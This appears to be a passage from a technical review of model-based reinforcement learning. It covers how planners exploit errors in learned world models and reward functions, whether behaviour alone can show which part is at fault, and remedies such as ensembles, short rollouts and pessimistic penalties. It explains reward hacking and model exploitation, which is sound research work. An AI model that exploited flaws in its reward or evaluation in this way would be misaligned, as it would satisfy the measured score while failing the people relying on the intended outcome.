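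Smith and Winkler recommend treating the scores sceptically by combining each one with a prior estimate. If all the scores are equally unreliable and share the same prior, this corrects the planner's expectations without changing which plan it picks. To pick a different plan, the planner needs some measure of which scores are less reliable. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the necessary probabilities would come from.

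### Reversals in how models rank policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as two transition functions ranking some pair of policies in opposite order, and reward hacking as two reward functions doing the same. Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. This pair of reward functions is therefore hackable. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either always or never cleans a given room, no such reversal is possible, though the reward may score two options equally when the owner would prefer one.

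This no longer holds when policies can make random choices. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 for the robot and 1 for the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 for the robot and 1.9 for the owner. If the robot always cleaned both rooms, the two policies would tie on its score, so a small change in probability turns a tie into a reversal. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, any two reward functions that rank policies differently will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of the functions gives every policy the same return. If the set of policies is finite, there is always an imperfect reward function that causes no reversals, apart from a degenerate case that the later paper identified.

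The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the first result to world models. It applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and all slight variations of it. If two transition functions rank the policies in such a set differently, they rank at least one pair in opposite orders, again unless one of them gives all the policies the same value.

The proof compares how small changes to the action probabilities affect the return under the two transition functions. If the direction of steepest improvement differs between them, some small change raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the directions instead agree throughout some region, they agree for all policies, because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The two rankings would then be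 identical.

Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee an imperfect reward function is harmless don't guarantee the same for an imperfect world model, even though every exploitable pair of transition functions has a corresponding hackable pair of reward functions.

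### The safe horizon

The theorem counts every reversal, however small. In practice a planner that confuses two almost equally good policies does little harm, so the paper adds a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if both preferences are stronger than ε. For this to happen, the errors in the two policies' returns must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one return must be wrong by more than ε. Lobel and Parr's bound rules that out as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

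H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For an error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the first squared term is zero and 4ε/δ is 400. Its square root is 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. The bound on the error in return at h = 11 is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, which matches the tolerance.

The paper also proves that this limit can't be raised. For example, suppose an arm can grip the cube from the left or the right and earns 1 for each step it holds on. The left grip never slips and the right grip slips with probability 0.01 per step, but the world model swaps these probabilities. At an effective horizon of 11, the left grip is actually worth 11 and the right grip 10, while the model predicts 10 and 11. With any longer horizon, this reversal would exceed the tolerance.

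Better models extend the safe horizon slowly. For small errors, the horizon grows roughly as √(ε/δ), so reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it only from 11 to about 33.

The formula assumes finite numbers of states and actions, but robot arms and latent variables take continuous values. It also assumes the reward is correct, so it doesn't cover a planner whose world model and goal are both wrong.

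Its measure of error is the maximum over all states and actions, which is a strict standard for a neural network. In a finite version of Lutter and colleagues' ball and cup task, δ would equal 1 if the model assigned probability 1 to the ball passing through the cup at just one state and action. The safe horizon would then be 1 + ε, or two steps for a tolerance of 1, however accurate the model was elsewhere.

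A large δ also doesn't necessarily produce a large reversal. In a three-state example with an effective horizon of 10, the largest policy reversal was 0.66 for a pair of transition functions with δ = 0.81, but 4.35 for a pair with δ = 0.64. The formula guaranteed safety only for tolerances above about 8.8 and 8.5, respectively.

Finally, the formula has no term for the search budget. Within the safe horizon, no search can find a reversal larger than ε, however many plans it compares. Beyond it, there may be a large reversal that a planner comparing ten plans would almost never find but one comparing 10,000 usually would. The theory gives no way to calculate the odds of finding it.

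## Whether behaviour alone can show which part is wrong

### Two levers, a coin and a gem

An agent is supposed to collect coins. It can pull lever A, which releases a gem, or lever B, which releases a coin, and it pulls lever A. Two different faults would each lead to this action. The agent's learned goal may score coins higher, as intended, while its world model has the levers the wrong way round, or its world model may be correct while its learned goal scores gems higher.

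Some algebra shows why. Let p be the probability, according to the world model, that lever A releases the coin and lever B the gem. Let C and G be the learned goal's scores for a coin and a gem. The agent expects a score of pC + (1 − p)G from lever A and (1 − p)C + pG from lever B, so it pulls lever A when

(2p − 1)(C − G) > 0.

The factor 2p − 1 depends only on the world model, and C − G depends only on the goal. The pull shows that the two factors have the same sign. Both are positive if the agent seeks coins and its world model has the levers reversed, and both are negative if it seeks gems and its world model has the levers right.

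More pulls of the same lever don't help show which part is wrong if the agent doesn't learn between attempts. Suppose an engineer starts out 90% sure of the goal and 95% sure of the world model, and treats the two as independent. After seeing the first pull, the engineer should put the probability of a goal error at 68%, because 0.1 × 0.95 is about twice 0.9 × 0.05. After a hundred more pulls, it is still 68%. An engineer who differed only in starting out 99% sure of the goal should instead put the probability of a world-model error at 84%.

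Two other tests do separate the explanations:

| Test | Seeks coins, levers reversed | Seeks gems, knows the levers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a lever | Lever A | Lever A |
| Choose between a coin and a gem on a table | Coin | Gem |
| Choose a lever after learning what each one does | Lever B | Lever A |

The table test takes the levers out of the decision, but the agent must still recognise a coin and predict that reaching for it will work. The teaching test sets p to 0, so the choice depends only on the goal. Its lessons must correct the world model without altering the goal, which may be difficult if both rely on the same encoder. An agent that takes the coin from the table but still pulls lever A after the lessons fits neither column. The lessons may have failed, or the learned goal may reward pulling lever A itself.

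### Recasting a world-model error as a goal error

The same ambiguity arises beyond the levers. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation, where the true and learned dynamics rank two policies in opposite order, can be recast as reward hacking. When the true dynamics are held fixed, there is always a second reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies.

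The construction is short. Let π be the policy that is really better and π′ the one that the faulty world model ranks higher. For each state and action, count the discounted visits that each policy makes in the true environment, F(π) and F(π′). The new reward R′ is the difference, F(π′) − F(π). Since a policy's return is the sum of reward times visits, π′ beats π under R′ by

Σ [F(π′) − F(π)]²,

summed over all states and actions. This is positive, because two policies with different true returns can't have identical visit counts.

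In the lever example, ignoring discounting, π pulls lever B and then holds a coin, while π′ pulls lever A and then holds a gem. R′ therefore gives +1 for pulling lever A, +1 for holding a gem, −1 for pulling lever B and −1 for holding a coin, so the total reward is 2 for lever A and −2 for lever B. An agent with this reward and a correct world model makes the same choice as a coin-seeking agent whose world model has the levers reversed.

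The result covers one pair of policies at a time, so the ranking of all the other policies under R′ may not match the faulty model's. Like the paper's other results, it assumes finite numbers of states and actions.

The converse is false. Suppose a robot should get a reward of 1 each time it presses a green button, whatever happens next, but its learned reward function gives that reward for pressing a red button instead. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing green has a return of 10 under the intended reward and 0 under the learned one, and these returns are swapped for always pressing red. No error in the world model could cause this reversal, because the returns don't depend on where the presses lead.

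Behaviour can therefore rule out the world model as the cause of a mistake when the intended reward depends only on the action. If the robot presses red, the fault must lie in the goal or the search. Putting the coin and gem on a table comes close to this, because the world model then has very little to predict.

### Why the observer must assume something about beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent acts almost optimally and knows how its environment works. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined what an observer can infer without assuming that the agent is rational. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a "planner" that turns the reward into a policy. The planner covers everything between reward and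 action, including false beliefs and poor search.

They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is trivial, since one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd explanations are almost that simple:

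- The agent has no preferences and follows the policy regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking whatever action the policy prescribes, and maximises its immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty of 1 for taking that action, and minimises its immediate reward.

A realistic account of someone's wishes, biases and mistakes takes longer to write down. Reversing both the goals and the way of choosing in such an account adds very little length, so we also can't use simplicity to tell a competent gem-seeker from an agent that dislikes gems and always picks the option it scores lowest.

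These results hold even when the observer knows the agent's whole policy and the true environment. The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must make assumptions that cannot be learned from observing behaviour.

Engineers who built a planner know how its code combines the world model with the learned goal, so they can rule out the possibility that it ignores its goal or minimises its score. They still can't tell from its choice in the lever example whether the world model or the goal is wrong, because a normal planner would make the same choice with either fault.

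Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a roughly correct assumption about the agent's beliefs doesn't guarantee a roughly correct inferred reward. Suppose the observer assumes that the agent expects a lever to give a coin with probability 0.9 and a gem with probability 0.1. If the goal gives 1,000 points for a coin from this lever and takes away 9,000 for a gem, the lever is worth 0 on average. A goal that gives no points for either prize also makes it worth 0, so the observer can't use choices about the lever to tell the two goals apart. But if the agent actually expects a coin with probability 0.899, the lever is worth −10 under the first goal and still 0 under the second. Larger rewards that cancel in the same way can make any error in the assumed probability matter, however small.

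Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way. If the assumed dynamics are wrong at all, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one has no guaranteed bound below 0.5. At 0.5, the two functions have almost nothing in common. This result holds for the three standard models of behaviour, in which the agent either always acts optimally or chooses better actions more often according to one of two formulas. A wrong assumption about the discount factor has the same effect.

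This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, including ones with huge rewards that cancel out. Typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model led to smaller ones.

### Watching the same goal in different environments

An observer who can change the environment learns much more than one who can only watch. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to square x, which sometimes passes through square y. The observer can't tell from this whether the agent values y. If the observer adds walls and finds that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, y must have some value to the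 agent, and its value relative to x is easier to estimate.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with full control over the dynamics can recover the reward of every state to any precision, apart from its units and zero point. The procedure has two stages:

1. Offer the agent a straight choice between two states by letting one action keep it where it is and another move it to the other state. Repeated knockout rounds find the best state and the worst state.
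2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds give the state's value.

Many comparisons can run in one environment, so about 21 environments are enough to reach a precision of 0.01 with 100 states. The coin and gem on the table are a single comparison from the first stage.

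The ambiguity can be severe when there is only one environment. Amin and Singh simulated mazes of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best single-maze method they tried was off by more than 5 points on the value of at least one square.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need only two environments, for an agent that chooses every action with some probability and better actions more often. They first show exactly how much one policy π leaves open. For any value function v that the observer cares to invent, the reward

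f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state)

makes the observed policy optimal, where λ sets how random the choices are. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent ones, since the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 100 values of v stay free.

A policy combines immediate reward with the value of what comes later, so an agent may enter a room because the room itself is rewarding or because it leads to a better one. Lowering the discount factor weakens only the second reason. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward, under sufficiently different discount factors or transition probabilities, together determine the reward up to a constant.

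Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to calculate from the transition probabilities whether environments differ enough. They also identify a common situation in which no number of environments is enough. If part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else, the agent could value sunshine highly without its behaviour showing it. This gap matters only if the agent gains a way to affect the weather.

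All three papers assume that the agent knows the dynamics of each environment it acts in, and therefore that its world model is correct. Suppose an agent's goal is to collect coins, but its world model swaps coins and gems in every environment. It will collect gems everywhere, and an engineer using these papers' methods will conclude that its goal is to collect gems.

They could still reveal less regular errors in the world model. With 100 states and 5 actions, two environments give Cao and colleagues' method 500 equations for 200 unknown values, so two arbitrary policies will usually fit no common reward. If no reward fits both, at least one assumption is false. The agent's world model may be wrong, its search may be poor, or its goal may have changed between environments, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which.

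### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Another approach estimates the dynamics along with the reward. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, point out that an agent's policy depends on both, so its choices contain information about the dynamics beyond the observed transitions. In an artificial decision problem and a transfer task, their joint method needed less data and estimated both parts more accurately. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) infers an agent's beliefs about the dynamics from its behaviour.

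Estimating the goal and the world model together doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how an algorithm that adjusts both to fit an expert's actions raises the reward for those actions and also changes the beliefs it attributes to the expert, so that the actions seem to lead to better states. Either change improves the fit. According to the paper, without some further constraint one cannot "disentangle the effect of truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics". The constraint is usually a prior, which plays the same role as the two engineers' starting beliefs about the levers. If the prior favours accurate beliefs, the algorithm will tend to attribute the error to the goal.

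Economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from a series of choices, such as when to replace a car. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews their methods, which developed separately from inverse reinforcement learning but use closely related equations, including the same formula for choice probabilities. In both fields, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Both also assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about the results of their actions. Someone might therefore keep an old car because they are fond of it or because they underestimate the cost of repairs.

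The difference matters when conditions change. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world, so there is little past data on what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences, used them to simulate other tax rates, and found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most people better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. If some of the apparent preferences were mistaken beliefs about costs, drivers might respond differently once they learned the true costs, just as a coin-seeking agent switches levers after its lessons.

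### Recovering the world model when the goal is known

An observer who already knows the goal can instead infer the world model from behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that accept instructions such as "reach this state, then that one". Their algorithm gives the agent a series of instructions, each of which it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. Each choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and together the choices narrow down the probability of each transition.

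The accuracy depends on two properties of the agent. One is n, the largest number of stages in the instructions it can handle. The other is its failure rate δ, which means that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and n is 101, an optimal agent reveals the probability to within 0.07. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the optimal one still reveals it to within 0.10. But an agent competent only at goals it can reach with its next action may reveal nothing, because a single policy can be optimal for such goals whatever the probabilities are.

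The proof requires a finite, unchanging environment that the agent observes fully and in which it can reach any state from any other. The method also worked when agents did not meet the assumption about competence. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals of every length tested. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

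This version recovers the true dynamics because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know what the agent's own world model predicts. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers those predictions if the agent plans nearly optimally according to its own model. The engineer could then compare the recovered probabilities with real transitions and see that the levers are reversed.

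But this works only if the agent pursues the goals in its instructions. Suppose its world model is correct, but the instruction "get a coin" makes it seek gems. It pulls lever A, which gives gems, and the algorithm wrongly infers that the agent's world model has the levers reversed. If the agent seeks a coin but its world model does have the levers reversed, inverse reinforcement learning makes the opposite mistake and infers that the agent seeks gems.

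### Models that predict only values

Unlike the world models discussed so far, some don't make predictions that an engineer could in principle compare with reality, such as whether a lever releases a coin. In 2020, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues introduced the *value equivalence principle*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* explains that this principle concerns when two models produce identical Bellman updates. A Bellman update recalculates a state's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value expected at the next step. A model trained only to predict values, roughly as in the game-playing system MuZero, needs to get only these numbers right.

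Suppose a lever releases a coin, worth 1, or a gem, worth 0, with equal probability. A value-equivalent model could predict that the lever always releases half a coin, worth 0.5. The lever never releases half a coin, but a planner that maximises expected reward would make the same choices with this model as with the true probabilities. If the engineer then changes the goal so that gems are also worth 1, the lever is worth 1, but the model still gives 0.5. The same model was adequate for the old goal but is wrong for the new one.

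A goal error during training can also end up in the part of such a model that is supposed to represent the dynamics. If the training values wrongly scored gems at 1, that network would learn to predict a state worth 1 whenever anyone pulled the lever.

Training one model to predict values for many different goals would make it harder for a model with wrong transition probabilities to predict the values correctly. If there were enough value functions and they differed enough, only the true transition probabilities would predict them all. Everything in a model trained for a single goal depends on that goal, so an engineer can't check the model against the real prizes without first deciding what each prize is worth.

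## Trials of ensembles, short rollouts and pessimism

An engineer who can't tell from a planner's behaviour which part of it is wrong can still apply a remedy for world-model errors and see whether the planner improves. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried three such remedies on simulated robots: using several world models instead of one, keeping rollouts short, and penalising actions whose results the model can't predict reliably. All three raised the robots' rewards. In 2024, an experiment with perfect dynamics suggested that the penalties had mostly been suppressing a fault other than world-model error, at least on the standard benchmark.

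### Planning with five models

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PETS, a planner that uses an ensemble of five networks as its world model. It works as follows:

1. Draw five training sets from the recorded transitions, sampling with replacement, so that each set repeats some transitions and leaves out others. Train one network on each set. A network predicts a normal distribution over next states, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single next state.
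2. For each candidate plan, make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each particle to a network. At every step, sample the particle's next state from its network's prediction.
3. Score the plan by the average reward of the 20 particles, and use CEM to search for better plans.
4. Carry out the first action and plan again. After each attempt at the task, add the new recordings to the data and retrain the networks.

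Suppose a sideways knock would leave the cube short of the square, but one of the five networks predicts that the cube slides onto it. If each network handles four particles, the knock scores 0.2, instead of the 1 it would score using that network alone. This is lower than the score for a careful grasp that all five networks predict will work 60% of the time. If all five networks make the same mistake about the knock, it still scores 1.

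The networks tend to disagree where data is scarce, because few examples there constrain their predictions. Faulty data, such as the wrong position labels in the Wall task, would probably cause the same error in all five.

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks, including a reaching robot arm and a running robot called the half-cheetah. On all four, PETS matched the final performance of PPO in fewer than 100 attempts. PPO is a standard *model-free* method, which learns from real experience without a world model. On the half-cheetah, PETS needed 125 times less data than PPO and 8 times less than SAC, another model-free method. The learning curves plot the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten runs, so they can't show whether a run later got worse.

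The comparison between types of model is more useful for understanding exploitation. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except cart-pole. A single probabilistic network ranked second, ahead of an ensemble of deterministic networks, which each predict one exact next state, so disagreement between networks can't fully explain the results. A single deterministic network came last.

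Lutter and colleagues point out that most of these simulators contain no randomness for a network to learn. They suggest that predicted noise helps partly because it makes imagined outcomes more variable, which reduces the risk of exploitation. Raising the temperature in Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom model had a similar effect.

### Training a policy on an ensemble

Kurutach and colleagues' ME-TRPO trains a policy inside an ensemble of networks instead of replanning at every step. The networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. At each step of an imagined rollout, the program picks one network at random to predict the next state. A policy that relies on one network's error therefore usually loses its advantage within a few steps.

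The program also uses the ensemble to decide when to pause policy training. After every five updates, it checks how many of the networks predict a higher return for the new policy than for the old one. Training continues as long as more than 70% do, with some allowance for temporary setbacks. When it pauses, the policy collects more real data, usually 3,000 time steps, and the networks are trained on it before the next round.

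ME-TRPO matched model-free methods on six simulated robots with about a hundredth of the data. Kurutach and colleagues also compared single models with ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 models. Performance improved as the ensemble grew, most clearly for the half-cheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant.

An experiment with a swimming robot showed exploitation directly. When a single model replaced the ensemble, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell. The reward formula was known, so a faulty learned goal can't explain this gap.

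How the program combined the networks also mattered. Using the mean or median of their predictions didn't prevent overfitting, and the half-cheetah's performance fell in later rounds. Keeping one network for a whole rollout could also let the policy overfit. Picking a new network at every step was the most reliable of the methods tested.

Kurutach and colleagues also tried using the policy's real performance to decide when to stop. This should have prevented exploitation almost completely, but it was not the best stopping rule. They explain that it was too cautious, so the policy explored too little and the model learned from poor data. When a robot can keep collecting data, a policy that exploits a model error also visits the situations where the model is wrong, and the new data can correct the model.

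### How far ensembles help

Lutter and colleagues measured the effect of ensemble size on a CEM planner. For networks that predict one exact next state, an ensemble doubled the reward in the ball and cup task. In the other tasks it added at most 20%, which made little visible difference to the robots' behaviour. Probabilistic networks gained more. For both types, ensembles of more than five networks did little better than ensembles of five. A single network got less reward but did not fail completely.

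Kurutach and colleagues found benefits from increasing the ensemble to as many as 20 networks, perhaps because policy training searches a model for errors more thoroughly than Lutter and colleagues' planner, which sampled only 200 to 500 plans for each decision, in a single round.

The floating humanoid is the clearest support for Lutter and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles aren't enough, because the planner found that plan while using an ensemble of five networks. The planner averaged their predicted rewards but didn't subtract a penalty when the networks disagreed. The result is evidence against averaging, but it doesn't show whether a disagreement penalty would have prevented the floating.

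### Short rollouts from real states

Short rollouts limit how far model errors can build up. MBPO, which Janner and colleagues introduced, randomly picks a state from the robot's recorded experience, runs the current policy from there for k steps in a model ensemble, and stores the imagined transitions. The robot can then practise the end of a 1,000-step task without the model having to predict the first 900 steps.

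Short rollouts need a value function to account for rewards after the last step. MBPO trains it with Bellman updates, so each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state.

Janner and colleagues first derived a bound on how far the real return could fall below the return predicted with these rollouts. By this bound, the best choice was k = 0, which means not using the model at all. The bound used a worst-case estimate of how quickly the model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. When they measured this growth, they found that it was slower with more training data. Putting the measured rate into the bound made short rollouts worthwhile.

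In the experiments, the method performed as well on the Ant task after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. For a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate enough to learn from but gave worse results, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate to be useful.

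Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation. For the hopping robot, a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real simulator were closely correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. This is good evidence that the policies weren't exploiting the learned dynamics. The comparison added up rewards over rollouts and didn't test the value estimates, so it doesn't show that the value function was accurate.

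The method is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends short rollouts for the same reason and says that training often uses 5 to 20 times as many imagined transitions as real ones. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

### Pessimism when no new data is available

In *offline* reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. The robot can't test a promising plan and find that it fails, so errors in the world model stay uncorrected. Two methods published in 2020, MOPO and MOReL, address this by making unfamiliar actions less attractive.

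MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced, keeps MBPO's short rollouts but changes the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a knock has a predicted return of 0.9 and a total estimated error of 0.5, while a grasp has a predicted return of 0.6 and a total estimated error of 0.1. With λ = 1, the knock scores 0.4 and the grasp 0.5, so the policy learns to grasp.

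Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's real error and λ is large enough, the penalised return can't exceed the policy's true return, so maximising it maximises a guaranteed minimum. The learned policy's true return is at least any other policy's true return minus twice that policy's total penalty. For example, if one policy has a true return of 50 and a penalty of 5, and another has a return of 70 and a penalty of 20, the learned policy must achieve at least 40, because the first gives a bound of 50 − 10 = 40 and the second gives 70 − 40 = 30. If the dynamics are perfect and u is zero everywhere, the method in theory finds the best policy.

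The program only approximates this, because nobody can calculate the model's real error without knowing the true dynamics. MOPO instead uses the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to choose. This version of u measures the uncertainty of the least certain network, so it can be large even when the networks agree, although people often describe MOPO as penalising disagreement.

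*MOReL* (2020) measures disagreement directly, by comparing the next states that the networks predict. It classifies a state and action as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. An unknown action ends the rollout in an extra state called HALT, with a large negative reward. Known actions keep their normal reward. With this rule, a knock whose predicted landing points differ by more than the threshold is worth almost nothing, however good a result some of the networks predict. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty has an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

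Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 sets of recordings from D4RL, a public benchmark, covering three simulated robots and four levels of skill. MOPO's average score was higher than MBPO's without a penalty on 11 of the 12 sets, though results often varied widely between runs. Methods without a world model did better than MOPO on all three sets recorded from a half-trained policy. They suggest that these recordings contain too few different actions for a model to generalise well.

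Two further tests required behaviour that the recordings didn't contain. In one, the half-cheetah had to jump, but the data only showed it running. MOPO's average return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded attempt. In the other, Ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, and the version without the penalty scored 14. The penalty clearly helped in this test, but the scores alone don't show which error it prevented.

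*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL both assume a known reward function. Neither is designed to detect a faulty learned goal. If the learned goal assigns too high a value to an outcome that the recordings cover well, the networks will predict that outcome confidently and the penalty will be small.

### Repairing a model from preferences

Pessimism steers a policy away from the world model's errors without correcting them. Sommer and Schilling corrected their model's errors by recording new episodes, but doing so can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two imagined rollouts looks more physically realistic. Someone who can't demonstrate how to drive a robot through a maze can still tell that a rollout is wrong if the robot passes through a wall.

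The method adapts a standard technique for learning a goal from preferences. Normally, a reward model scores two sequences of behaviour, and training adjusts it until the preferred sequence tends to score higher. RENEW instead scores each sequence by its log-likelihood under the world model, which measures how probable the model considers those transitions. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first sequence is

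P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two log-likelihoods. If they are −6 for a realistic route and −4 for one through a wall, the formula gives the realistic route only a 12% chance of being preferred. When the person chooses it anyway, training makes its transitions more probable and those of the other route less probable.

The wording of the question put to people determines which part of the system their answers train. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two imagined routes through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes only three because it passes through a wall. If people are asked which route is better for the task, they may choose the shorter one, and a reward model trained on that answer would reinforce the exploitation. If they are asked which route is more realistic, they should choose the longer one.

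A single preference contains little information about a set of transitions. Models trained from scratch on small puzzles needed about a million preferences to match the accuracy of models trained on 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions. To need fewer preferences, RENEW starts rollouts more often from states where an ensemble's predictions disagree, and recalculates the disagreement after each round of training.

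They then tested it on models that had already learned mazes from 500 transitions per network. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly after training on 1,600 preferences, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before repair | Preferences from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
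| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, preferences from random states made the pretrained model less accurate, while RENEW, which selects the states to ask about, improved it. The researchers suggest that random sampling overwrites transitions the model had already learned correctly.

These results don't yet show how well people could supply the preferences, because a program that knew the true transitions did so, choosing the prediction closer to the truth. The maze test measured accuracy and disagreement, which are only indirect evidence about exploitation, because a planner may need just one wrong transition to find a route through a wall. Starting from states where the networks disagree will also tend to miss errors that they all share.

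### Perfect dynamics made the penalties fail

If MOPO and similar methods work by guarding against world-model errors, they should work at least as well when the model has no errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned dynamics with the true simulator while keeping the same recordings, short rollouts and policy training procedure.

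With perfect dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and their successors all become zero. This makes the methods identical, and one set of results covers them all. The table compares these results with those of MOBILE, the leading penalty method at the time, run with learned dynamics. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The last two columns show the researchers' own method, RAVL, described below.

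| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned dynamics | Penalty methods, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
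| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, all three scores fell below 8. On the medium recordings, which come from a half-trained policy, the score dropped from 87.7 to 7.2. Scores on the half-cheetah mostly held up, so the paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong for that robot.

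Replacing the learned dynamics with perfect ones removed the model's errors, but it also removed the penalty. When Sims and colleagues kept the learned dynamics but trained without a penalty, performance was also poor on Walker2d's medium-expert recordings, and they saw similar trends on other sets. Since training without a penalty failed with both learned and perfect dynamics, the penalty must have been preventing a fault that perfect dynamics don't remove.

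They also ran MOPO on the same Walker2d recordings with several penalty strengths, blending the learned predictions with the true ones in stages. MOPO failed as the dynamics became more accurate, so the problem could appear as engineers improve their world models, not only in the artificial case of a perfect one.

### Values that training uses but never corrects

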